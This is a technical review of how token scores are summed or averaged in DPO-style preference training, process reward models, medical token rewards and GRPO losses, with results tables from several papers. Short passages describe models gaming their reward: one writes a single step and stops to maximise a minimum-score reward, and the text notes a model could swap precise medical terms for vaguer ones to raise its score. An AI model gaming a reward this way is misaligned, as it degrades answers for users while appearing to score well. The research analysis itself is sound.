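Averaging did not keep answers short. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO made Mistral-Base's answers about 60% longer than before, and SimPO doubled their length. In other settings, SimPO made answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, the SimPO version averaged 15 tokens per answer, compared with 250 for DPO. In one case, the preferred answer offered to provide some links, and the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" Stock phrases like this have a high mean log-probability.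 GPT-4 still judged SimPO's answers better than the starting model's 79% of the time, so the win rate alone would not have shown that the answers were too short. On summaries, SimPO won only 33% of the time.

#### SimPER

SimPER (2025) removes β and γ as well. Its loss is the geometric mean probability of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one:

exp(ℓ₂) − exp(ℓ₁).

Dividing by length is necessary here because the full probability of a long response is too close to zero for the model to learn from it.

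In SimPER, the size of the gradient on each token's log probability is the response's geometric mean probability divided by its length, so training does little to push down a rejected response that is already improbable. Xiao and colleagues report that the likelihood of preferred responses falls less under SimPER than under SimPO, and that SimPER beats earlier methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. SimPER also drops the sigmoid, so those gains don't measure the value of averaging alone.

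### Mean log-ratios in 2025 and 2026

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and changes only the aggregation rule, replacing S₁ − S₂ with m₁ − m₂. Some researchers now treat it as the standard version. For example, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, use "DPO" to mean the normalized loss unless they say otherwise, citing an earlier comparison that favoured it.

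Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, provide a direct comparison of sums and means. Their data record how strongly annotators preferred one response. The loss requires a larger margin for a stronger preference, then divides the result by a scale that a small network predicts from the prompt:

(reward difference − required margin) / scale.

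A large scale softens the loss for prompts whose preferences seem noisy. The reward difference can use summed or averaged log-ratios. The table gives win rates against plain DPO for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two prompt sets, with a reward model as the judge.

| Loss | 400 prompts, sum | 400 prompts, mean | 800 prompts, sum | 800 prompts, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 58.1% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 56.6% |
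| Margin and learned scale | 59.4% | 68.0% | 55.8% | 65.3% |

The 800 prompts are the cleaner test, because Khorasani and colleagues had selected the winning model on the 400. On the 800, averaging added 1.8 points (within the noise) without the learned scale and 9.5 points with it. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining averaging with the learned scale.

Summing rewards over tokens can make a prompt's preferences look noisier because its response lengths vary more. Suppose the preferred response's reward is higher by the same amount per token in every pair, but response lengths vary by 50% around their average at one prompt and by 10% at another. The summed reward differences then vary by the same percentages. The network gives the first prompt a larger scale, as if its preferences were noisier, although they are equally clear. If the rewards are averaged over tokens instead,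 both prompts get the same scale.

The model with means and a learned scale also wrote slightly shorter answers than DPO, so its wins can't be due to longer answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the learned scale, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The results come from one random seed, and the baselines were tuned less.

*Limite 1B* describes a current use of mean log-ratios to train a small model for mathematics. The developers averaged the log-ratios so that the loss would favour neither short nor long solutions, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens in this setting. Training consisted of 140 updates of 128 pairs each, with β = 5. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred solutions, and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

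With answers limited to about 64,000 tokens, the DPO stage raised accuracy on three of seven benchmarks, by up to 5.7 points, and lowered it on four, by up to 4.9. The token limit may have affected these results. Doubling it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2.5 points before the DPO stage and by 6.8 points after it, which would be expected if more solutions had become too long for the lower limit. The runs also differed in other settings, so this is only weak evidence that averaging did not keep answer length steady. *Limite 1B* reports no run with summed log-ratios for comparison.

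### The case for and against averaging

Averaging prevents a response from getting a higher reward just by summing many small log-ratios, and it gives both responses in a pair the same total weight in the training update. This helps when the lengths in a dataset reflect the habits of the models that wrote the responses. Averaging also lets the same value of β work for short chats and long solutions.

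The main objection to averaging is that the derivation of DPO requires the sum. Dividing by the number of tokens, n, amounts to replacing β with β/n, so long responses are held less closely to the reference model than short ones. Suppose two responses each have an average log-ratio of 0.02, and so equal normalized rewards. If one has 100 tokens, the model is about 7 (e²) times as likely as the reference to write it. If the other has 300 tokens, the factor is about 400 (e⁶). Equal normalized rewards therefore correspond to larger changes in probability for longer responses. This may be one reason why averaging doesn't reliably shorten answers.

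Averaging also reduces the effect of a few decisive tokens. Two solutions may differ only in one number, which makes one of them wrong. If their log-ratios differ only at that token, by 3, the mean log-ratios differ by 0.3 in a 10-token answer and by 0.003 in a 1,000-token answer. The summed log-ratios differ by 3 in both cases.

Finally, a longer response may deserve a higher reward. A thorough answer to a medical question can be better than a single fluent sentence because it contains more of what the patient needs, and annotators can be right to prefer it. An average measures how much training has favoured the typical token, so a short answer can score as high as the thorough one. The earlier finding that normalization lowered the scores of a token-weighted version of DPO is consistent with this concern. Removing the advantage of length also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn quality,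 since it may learn to rely on some other feature instead.

The choice therefore depends on why the preferred responses in the data are longer. If annotators value the extra content, the sum keeps a signal that the mean discards, but if the extra length is padding, the mean or an explicit penalty is safer. The penalty has the advantage of adjustable strength, while the mean applies one fixed correction.

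### Preference accuracy

Researchers also use implicit rewards to evaluate held-out pairs, counting how often the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one. This *preference accuracy* depends on whether token scores are summed or averaged, just as training does. In the opening example, suppose the trained model gives the preferred response a mean log-probability of −1.0 and the rejected one −1.1.

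| Score | Preferred (300 tokens) | Rejected (100 tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-ratios | 6 | 4 | Correct |
| Mean log-ratio | 0.02 | 0.04 | Wrong |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −300 | −110 | Wrong |
| Mean log-probability | −1.0 | −1.1 | Correct |

In practice, the implicit reward and the mean log-probability often rank a pair of responses differently. Meng and colleagues examined the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its implicit reward. In almost half of them, the preferred response had the lower mean log-probability. A developer could therefore report high accuracy for this model using the implicit reward, but roughly chance accuracy using the mean log-probability.

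The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Meng and colleagues found higher accuracy for SimPO than for DPO on held-out pairs, but they scored each model with its own reward, so the gap reflects differences in both training and scoring. Wu and Echarghaoui trained with mean log-ratios but computed accuracy from mean log-probabilities, without the reference model. This let them compare models trained with seven different references on one scale, but the accuracy they report is not that of the reward optimized in training.

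When log-ratios are summed, the mix of response lengths in the test set can determine a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge's average log-ratio per token is 0.02 on every response, good or bad. It always picks the longer response, so it scores 60% if the preferred response is longer in 60% of the pairs. If its average were −0.02, it would always pick the shorter one and score 40% on the same pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with longer and shorter preferred responses would reveal this, because the judge would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other.

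## Reward models that score steps or tokens

DPO derives a reward from the language model's own probabilities, while a process reward model is usually a separate model that scores each step of a worked solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes a common design. The model takes as input the question and the solution, with a special marker after each step. At each marker, a small added network converts the model's internal state into the probability that the step is correct. Most process reward models process text from left to right, so a step's score depends on earlier steps but not later ones.

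*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* gives the example of a five-step solution that miscalculates the lowest point of a parabola in its third step. A standard process reward model gave the steps 1.00, 0.91, 0.46, 0.01 and 0.00. The solution as a whole would score 0.00 using the minimum or the last score, 0.48 using the mean and 1.00 using the maximum.

Developers often use these scores for *best-of-N selection*. A language model writes N solutions to a question, the reward model scores their steps, and an aggregation rule turns the step scores into one score per solution. The solution with the highest score becomes the answer. Accuracy therefore depends on the solutions, the reward model and the aggregation rule.

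The rule for combining scores can affect accuracy as much as the choice of reward model. Gadetsky and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each question in three mathematics benchmarks. On average, at least one of the eight was right for 69.1% of questions, but accuracy with the ten reward models they compared was only 60.0% to 60.8%. In a separate test with four other language models, using the product of a solution's scores instead of its last score changed average accuracy by up to one percentage point. Rankings of reward models may therefore partly reflect differences in the rule, unless researchers use the same rule for every model.

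### Deleting one step

Zheng built StrictPRMBench to isolate the effect of the rule that combines step scores. Each question has a fixed pool of 32 solutions, all written by the same language model, and every rule gets the same step scores. The main test removes one step that the later reasoning needs, such as a calculation whose result appears later, but keeps the final answer. The reward model rescores the shortened solution, which then replaces another candidate in the pool. Zheng counts how often each rule's selection changes.

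Multiplying step scores tends to reward such deletions because removing a score below 1 raises the product, whatever the step contained. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below that mean. In Zheng's illustration, a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the 0.7 raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65 and the geometric mean from 0.82 to 0.87. Deleting one of the 0.9s instead would raise the product to 0.50 but lower the geometric mean to 0.80. These figures assume that the other scores stay the same, but in the actual test the reward model can give the remaining steps lower scores because of the gap.

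The test covers seven reward models and two benchmarks, for 14 combinations. The two InternLM2 models normally give one score to a whole text, but Zheng adapted them to score each successive part of a solution. The table shows how often each rule's selection changed.

| Reward model | GSM8K, product | GSM8K, geometric mean | MATH-500, product | MATH-500, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B | 32.6% | 5.8% | 31.2% | 13.3% |
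| InternLM2-7B | 15.6% | 6.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 10.2% | 3.9% | 19.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 4.0% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| RLHFlow-8B | 4.4% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| Skywork-7B | 24.1% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Skywork-1.5B | 22.0% | 11.6% | 21.0% | 8.9% |

The product's selection changed more often in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). After correction for multiple tests, the difference was statistically significant in all combinations except Qwen-7B on both benchmarks and RLHFlow-8B on GSM8K. The product's selection also changed more often than the minimum's, by 10.1 points, and the last score's, by 12.7 points.

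Zheng points out a flaw in the procedure. The shortened solution nearly always replaced the last candidate in the list, which was sometimes the one a rule had already selected. The rule then had to change its selection, regardless of how it treated the deletion. Excluding these cases leaves 4,459 of the 4,622 tests, and the average difference is almost the same, at 9.9 points. In the remaining tests, every change of selection was a switch to the shortened solution.

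The evidence against the product is weakest for the Qwen model, whose developers used the product to select solutions. After the exclusions, the selected solution changed on 12 of 397 GSM8K questions under the product and on 7 under the geometric mean. On MATH-500, it changed on 17 and 11 of 302 questions, respectively. Differences this small could be due to chance. A pilot with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was also inconclusive, with 13 changes under the product and 8 under the geometric mean on 143 questions.

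On the original pools, Qwen-7B's accuracy was nearly the same under the product and the geometric mean. The 95% interval for the difference on MATH-500 runs from 0.8 points in favour of the geometric mean to 2 points in favour of the product, so Zheng doesn't claim that the two rules are equally accurate.

#### How much the changes matter

Zheng reports human judgments of 200 pairs in which the geometric mean and the product had selected different solutions after a deletion. Most raters preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 pairs and the product's choice in one. Most had no preference in 84 pairs, and the remaining two pairs had no majority. The product's choices had fewer steps by design, so some raters may have preferred the other solutions because they were longer.

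In 374 of 420 pairs from pools without deletions, the majority had no preference. These pairs compared the product with another rule, not always the geometric mean. The deletion test therefore seems to expose a weakness that people rarely notice in ordinary selections.

The reward models did respond to missing reasoning. Zheng compared how often the product of the step scores rose after deleting a necessary step and after deleting a harmless one, such as a restatement. Deleting a necessary step raised the product less often in all 14 combinations. For Math-Shepherd on GSM8K, the gap was 41 percentage points. The two kinds of deletion came from different questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

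Zheng also acknowledges that all the questions are mathematical, that one language model wrote every solution, and that no experiment shows that a rule less affected by deletions selects more correct answers on new questions. The public records lack the step scores of the shortened solutions from the main test, so other researchers can recount the recorded selections but can't try a new rule on the same test without scoring those solutions again. Zheng withdrew an apparent replication by three experts because their completed workbooks were identical files, and withheld results for pools of eight solutions because the detailed records were missing. Qwen's developers used pools of eight, so the benchmark doesn't reproduce their setup.

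### Why studies favour different rules

Other studies compare rules by the accuracy of the selected answers and reach different conclusions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* averages accuracy over 54 combinations of reward model, training objective, benchmark and solution writer. The mean was highest at 47.45%, followed by the minimum (47.34%), the product (47.01%) and the maximum (45.88%). Gadetsky and colleagues compared only the last score and the product. The last score did slightly better on two of their four language models, did slightly worse on one and tied on the fourth. The largest gap was 24.7% against 23.7%, for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

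*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the minimum, the mean and the last score on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law, biology and philosophy. The minimum gave the largest improvement overall. Earlier, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that, on mathematics problems, the minimum generally worked well for best-of-N selection and the product for weighted voting. In weighted voting, each solution votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its score.

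Weighted voting can favour a different rule from best-of-N because it uses the size of the scores, while best-of-N uses only their order. Suppose a ten-step solution scores 0.95 on every step, and several others score 0.8 on every step and agree on a different answer. The strong solution wins under best-of-N whether the rule takes the minimum or the product of the step scores. In weighted voting with minimums, two weaker solutions outvote it, since their combined weight is 1.6. With products, the strong solution has a weight of 0.60 and each weaker one has 0.11, so outvoting it takes six. Whether using products helps depends on how well the reward model separates sound solutions from flawed ones.

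#### What the training labels mean

The best rule also depends on what the reward model learned to predict. Some models learn from judgments of whether each step is correct, such as the human judgments in the PRM800K dataset. Others learn from *rollouts*, in which a language model continues the solution several times from a given step. The step's label depends on how often those continuations reach the right answer. The Math-Shepherd dataset uses this method.

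Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCAN* that a reward model trained on rollouts learns how likely the continuing model is to reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. Their basic labelling method runs eight continuations from a step and labels it correct if at least one reaches the right answer. If a step is wrong but the continuing model repairs the error 20% of the time, the step is labelled correct with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed, it is labelled incorrect 43% of the time.

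This difference matters most for the last score. Suppose a reward model that predicts eventual success gives a correct solution scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0. The early scores are low because the problem is hard. The last score, 1.0, is based on the full solution, which has overcome that difficulty. The minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.23, because both still count early uncertainty that later steps resolved.

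A reward model that scores each step separately might give a flawed solution scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The third step contains an error, and the later steps follow correctly from it. The solution's overall score is 0.1 if we take the minimum but 0.9 if we take the last score, which hides the error. The last score may also be unreliable because the reward model may not have been trained on steps that follow an error. Gadetsky and colleagues note that correctness can become ambiguous after the first error, so training often uses only the steps up to that point.

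The results of Sun and colleagues fit this explanation. The last score did poorly with reward models trained on human step labels but much better with models trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. It also did better when training combined step labels with labels for whether the final answer was correct. The VersaPRM result fits too. Zeng and colleagues had a language model find the first bad step in each solution and discarded everything after it, so training taught their reward model to detect errors but didn't teach it to make the last score a summary.

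Gadetsky and colleagues tested two rules for scoring a whole solution, the product of its step scores and the last step score, and the two nearly tied. This is unsurprising, because their reward model gives some support to both. Its training objective defines the probability that a solution contains no error as the product of its step scores, so the product has an exact meaning. The prompt also tells the model to mark every step after an error as wrong, so the last score can reflect the whole solution.

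The training objective matters as well as the labels. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* trained all its reward models on Math-Shepherd's labels but used three objectives. The accuracies below are averages of its detailed results for each objective.

| Training objective | Product | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify each step as right or wrong | 46.5% | **46.7%** | 46.5% | 43.4% |
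| Predict a numerical value for each step | 47.5% | 47.7% | **48.1%** | 46.6% |
| Rank steps within a solution | 47.1% | 47.6% | **47.8%** | 47.6% |

The maximum is clearly the worst rule for the classifiers, but it nearly matches the mean for the models trained to rank steps. The ranking objective trains a model to score each correct step above the correct steps before it and well above any wrong step, so the highest score may show how far a solution got before going wrong. For a classifier, a high maximum shows only that at least one step looked right.

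These arguments are a sensible starting point for choosing a rule, but they don't settle the choice. Ding and colleagues trained on rollouts and still used the minimum. With pools of eight solutions, their best reward model averaged 70.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for one trained on human labels. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* didn't test the last score, which is the rule these arguments favor for rollout labels. The gaps between the leading rules are small enough that a different set of questions could reverse them, so a developer should compare rules on questions set aside for that purpose.

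A rule for combining step scores can select good solutions and still be a poor training target. Gadetsky and colleagues trained language models to increase an approximate minimum of the scores for their steps. After about 100 updates, one model began writing a single sensible step and then stopping. Using the minimum favors this strategy because every extra step is another chance of a low score. The reward model must also have given the single step a high score, so the minimum was probably not the only cause.

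### Token rewards for medical answers

A language model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model that scores individual tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, tested this on medical questions, where one wrong term can make an otherwise good answer dangerous. They measured how often the better of two answers received the higher sequence score, which would happen half the time by chance.

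Besides the usual rules, they tested *lowest-k averages*, which take the mean of the k lowest token scores in an answer. This is the minimum when k = 1 and the ordinary mean when k equals the number of tokens. The table includes two families of trained models, COR and Qwen3. RA probably marks the variants that also receive retrieved reference material. The token scores are either log-probabilities or log-ratios against the model before DPO.

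| Variant | Token score | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Lowest 5 | Lowest 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COR-RA | Log-probability | **63.3%** | 57.0% | 54.5% | 58.5% | **63.3%** |
| COR-RA | Log-ratio | 61.1% | **62.9%** | 52.6% | 53.7% | 60.8% |
| COR | Log-probability | **62.7%** | 56.6% | 54.5% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| COR | Log-ratio | **61.5%** | 58.0% | 56.3% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 | Log-probability | **62.0%** | 52.9% | 52.0% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
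| Qwen3 | Log-ratio | 62.7% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 61.6% | **63.6%** |
| Qwen3-RA | Log-probability | **62.3%** | 55.6% | 50.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-RA | Log-ratio | 61.7% | 51.7% | 51.5% | 62.2% | **66.2%** |

Xu and colleagues consider the lowest-20 average the most robust rule and adopt it as their default. It has the best single result, but the sum is steadier across the eight variants, with accuracy ranging from 61.1% to 63.3%, compared with 56.8% to 66.2% for the lowest-20 average. Overall, accuracy averages 62.2% with the sum, 61.5% with the lowest-20 average, 55.7% with the mean, and 52.8% with the minimum. The table also doesn't support the paper's claim that log-ratios consistently work better than log-probabilities, since they were better in only one of four comparisons with the sum.

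The sum's dependence on length, which Xu and colleagues criticize, may help explain its strong results. They report that their annotators tend to favour concise answers when judging correctness. A sum of log-probabilities also tends to be higher for short answers, so it could pick the preferred answer partly by length. The lowest-20 average shares this advantage to some extent, since a longer answer has more chances to contain improbable tokens, but the mean has much less of it.

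The table's "length ratio" column has the same value for all four variants in each model family, so it doesn't measure the effect of the token score or the aggregation rule. It therefore can't show how much of the sum's success comes from length. The accompanying text gives 0.6328 as a length ratio, but in the table that number is the accuracy of another rule, which standardizes the scores before averaging them. That rule was the most accurate for COR-RA with log-ratios, slightly ahead of the mean.

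The sum and the lowest-20 average may also give similar results because the same tokens dominate both. Suppose a 200-token answer has 20 difficult tokens that average −4 and 180 easy ones that average −0.05. The difficult tokens contribute −80 of the total −89. The lowest-20 average is −4, while the mean is only −0.45 because the easy tokens dilute it.

Leaving out the first token of each sentence, which is hard to predict, raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points and lowered it in three of the eight variants. So these tokens can't be the main reason the mean performs poorly, although Xu and colleagues blame them for it.

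The minimum was less accurate than the mean in every variant. A single improbable token may be an error, but it may also be a rare drug name or an unusual word choice. Averaging several low scores makes the result depend less on one such token. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight variants when k increased from 10 to 20, the largest value in the table, so a higher k might have raised it further.

#### A false term in a fluent sentence

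One of the paper's examples shows how averaging can hide an error. A sentence states that "sodium guaiacol sulfate", a false medical term, is a surfactant. The sentence's mean log-probability of −1.13 looks unremarkable, but the lowest token score within the term is −19.41. In a 300-token answer, changing one token's score from −1.13 to −19.41 lowers the sum by 18.28 but the mean by only 0.06. If that token replaces one with a score of −4 among the 20 lowest, the average of those 20 scores falls by 0.77.

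To find such terms, Xu and colleagues subtract the sentence's mean score from the lowest token score in the term. The result for the false term is −18.28. In their comparison sentence about a patient with active ulcerative colitis, a real disease, the term scores −3.40 and the sentence averages −1.70. The difference is only −1.70, so the method accepts the term.

Comparing a token's score with the rest of its sentence is reasonable, since a low score is more suspicious when the other words are predictable. But these two examples don't show that the comparison is necessary. Xu and colleagues present it as an improvement on a fixed threshold, such as flagging every token below −10, but that threshold would also flag the false term and accept the real one. A more convincing example would be a correct but rare term that scores below −10 in a sentence where the other words are also improbable.

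Neither method can detect a false statement to which the model assigns a high probability. If a model has learned a common medical misconception, every token of it may have a high score, and then no aggregation rule can flag it. Conversely, rare but correct terms can have low scores. If a developer uses the lowest-20 average as a training reward, a model could raise its reward by replacing the precise name of a disease or drug with a vaguer, more predictable phrase, which would make its answers less useful to patients and doctors.

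## Reinforcement learning losses and the reading of longer answers

Developers often train reasoning models with a single reward per answer, such as 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise, rather than scoring every step with a process reward model. The training loss still has a term for every token, so it needs a rule for aggregating these terms. That rule determines how strongly the reward affects training on each token, and it can change the length of the model's answers.

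A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers and each answer gets a reward. The *advantage* of an answer compares its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If half of the answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If one of eight is right, it has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

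All tokens in an answer share its advantage. Each token's term in the objective is this advantage times the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. The objective limits how much a large change in probability can count. Training therefore makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

### Two ways to average the token terms

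Let cᵢₜ be the term for token t of answer i, nᵢ the number of tokens in that answer, and N the number of tokens in the whole group. The original GRPO objective averages within each answer first and then across answers:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ cᵢₜ.

The main alternative averages over all tokens in the group at once:

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ cᵢₜ.

The *answer average* divides each token's advantage by the length of its own answer, while the *token average* divides it by the average answer length in the group. Both also divide by G, which the table omits. Suppose a group has two right answers of 2,000 tokens each and two wrong ones of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens.

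| Answer | Answer average, per token | Whole answer | Token average, per token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens (two of these) | +0.0005 | +1 | +0.00044 | +0.89 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.00044 | −0.44 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −1 | −0.00044 | −1.78 |

Under the answer average, each token of the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty given to each token of the short one. Under the token average, tokens in both answers get the same penalty, so the long answer has four times as much influence on the update.

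### Did longer answers mean deeper reasoning?

DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek reported the model's answers growing longer as its performance improved, and described an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider its earlier steps. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's interpretation that the model had learned to give problems "more thinking time".

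Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of this growth in answer length may have come from averaging the loss over each answer's tokens. Dividing by length gives each token more weight in a short answer than in a long one, so training should favour short answers when they are right and long answers when they are wrong.

Suppose a model has made an error it can't recover from, and at the next token it is equally likely to stop at 1,000 tokens or continue to 4,000. The answer is wrong either way, so the reward is the same. But dividing by length gives that token a weight of −0.001 if the model stops and −0.00025 if it continues, so on average training makes continuing more likely. If the answer were certain to be right, dividing by length would make stopping more likely. The bias can therefore lengthen wrong answers specifically only if the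 model's predictions differ between answers that are going wrong and answers that are going right.

Liu and colleagues propose dividing by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of by each answer's own length. The gradient of the expected reward weights every token by the advantage and doesn't divide by the answer's length. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the answers get right.

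They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly, but under Dr. GRPO their length levelled off, and wrong answers on the benchmarks were much shorter than under GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, which could have been mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length.

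This is good evidence that the loss can lengthen answers without a matching gain in accuracy. It doesn't isolate the effect of averaging within each answer, because Dr. GRPO changes two things. It also leaves open how much of R1-Zero's growth in answer length came from averaging. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions and measured the average length of the answers as text strings.

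| Answers | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Right and wrong answers lengthened by almost the same factor. If averaging over each answer's tokens had been the main cause, wrong answers should have lengthened more. The comparison is imperfect, since R1-Zero correctly answers many questions that the base model got wrong, and harder questions tend to need longer answers. Still, it supports the claim that averaging explains part of the growth more than the claim that it explains most of it.

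Other researchers had reproduced the growth in length with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all five did, so the PPO results don't rule out the averaging explanation.

### The token average in DAPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, switched to the token average because, with the answer average, the model learns too little from good long solutions and is penalized too weakly for gibberish and repetition in bad ones. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes to GRPO one at a time. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

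| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Allowing larger increases for unlikely tokens | 38% |
| Penalizing answers near or over the length limit | 41% |
| Token average | 42% |
| Replacing questions with all right or all wrong answers | 50% |

The token average added only one point, less than a third of one problem. Yu and colleagues value it more for stable training and what they consider healthier growth in length. Its effect may also have been smaller because it was added after a length penalty.

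Within a group, DAPO's token average gives the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO's constant divisor. But DAPO's divisor grows as answers get longer, so its updates shrink.

#### Noise from long answers

Long answers also make the updates noisier. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) generated 128 answers to one mathematics question with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the variance of an answer's gradient rose roughly in proportion to its length. This is a reason to give long answers less weight, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff that reduces bias but increases variance.

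He et al. propose weights proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, rescaled so that their total doesn't depend on length. On a number puzzle, DAPO with this rule reached in 375 steps the accuracy that took 1,000 steps without it. Their proof that the rule is unbiased assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to its expected gradient, which is false when wrong answers tend to be longer. The rule reduces noise, but for any α above zero it still penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, which is the problem that Liu et al. identified.

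### Balanced Aggregation

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) finds a bias in each average. The answer average gives long answers too little weight per token. The token average makes the balance between encouraging right answers and discouraging wrong ones depend on answer length. In the example above, it gives the right answers a total weight of +1.78 and the wrong ones −2.22, although the advantages add up to zero.

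Huang and colleagues average over tokens separately for the right answers and the wrong ones, then combine the two averages, weighted by the number of answers in each set. In the example, each token of a right answer gets +0.0005 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.0004. The totals are +2 and −2, and the long wrong answer now gets the same penalty per token as the short one. For rewards that aren't just right or wrong, they replace the counts with sums of advantages.

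They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question and 500 training steps. The table gives average accuracy on six reasoning and coding benchmarks at the end of training, with the highest accuracy during training in parentheses.

| Model and training set | Answer average | Token average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | **34.5%** (35.8%) | 33.6% (36.0%) | 34.2% (**36.3%**) |
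| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% (**49.5%**) | 43.6% (48.8%) | **47.0%** (49.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% (34.1%) | 32.9% (**35.4%**) | **33.2%** (34.2%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% (48.1%) | 43.5% (48.4%) | **46.4%** (**48.8%**) |

Averaged over the four settings, final accuracy is 40.2% for the balanced rule, 39.3% for the answer average and 38.4% for the token average. Peak accuracy is nearly the same for the balanced rule (42.2%) and the token average (42.1%). The benefit is therefore mostly a smaller decline late in training, so a developer who keeps the best checkpoint would gain little.

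Huang and colleagues also predict when each of the older rules should work better. They expect the token average to do better when answer lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They expect the answer average to do better when lengths vary less but right and wrong answers differ greatly in average length, as with Qwen3-1.7B. The results only partly support these predictions. In two of the four settings, the predicted rule has both the higher peak and the higher final accuracy. In the other two, one rule has the higher peak and the other has the higher final accuracy.

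As further evidence of bias, they show that the loss drifted well above zero under the token average but stayed near zero under the other two rules. This follows from the arithmetic. All the probability ratios are 1 at the start of an update, so the token-average loss is above zero whenever wrong answers are longer on average (0.11 in the example). The drift confirms a length gap, but it doesn't show that the gap harmed training. The unequal totals aren't necessarily an error either, since the gradient of the expected reward has the same imbalance.

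### When the token average favours length

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that the token average "quietly rewards length independent of correctness" and recommends the answer average. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, partly because Verma mixes up the two averages. Verma's explanation, that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens, describes the answer average. But Verma is right that long answers have more total influence under the token average.

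Whether that influence lengthens answers depends on which answers are longer, the right ones or the wrong ones. *EviRover* (2026) proves that, under the token average, the total weight on right answers minus the total weight on wrong ones is proportional to the covariance of length and advantage. This difference is positive when right answers are longer on average and negative when wrong answers are.

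A toy model makes the effect on length explicit. Suppose a model stops with the same probability after every token, and training can change only that probability. An n-token answer with a positive advantage then pushes the model towards longer answers in proportion to n/μ − 1, where μ is the model's average length, and one with a negative advantage pushes the opposite way. Adding up these pushes for a group with right and wrong answers gives a simple condition for each rule:

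- The token average lengthens answers if the right ones have a higher average length than the wrong ones.
- The answer average lengthens them if the wrong ones have a higher average value of 1/n than the right ones.

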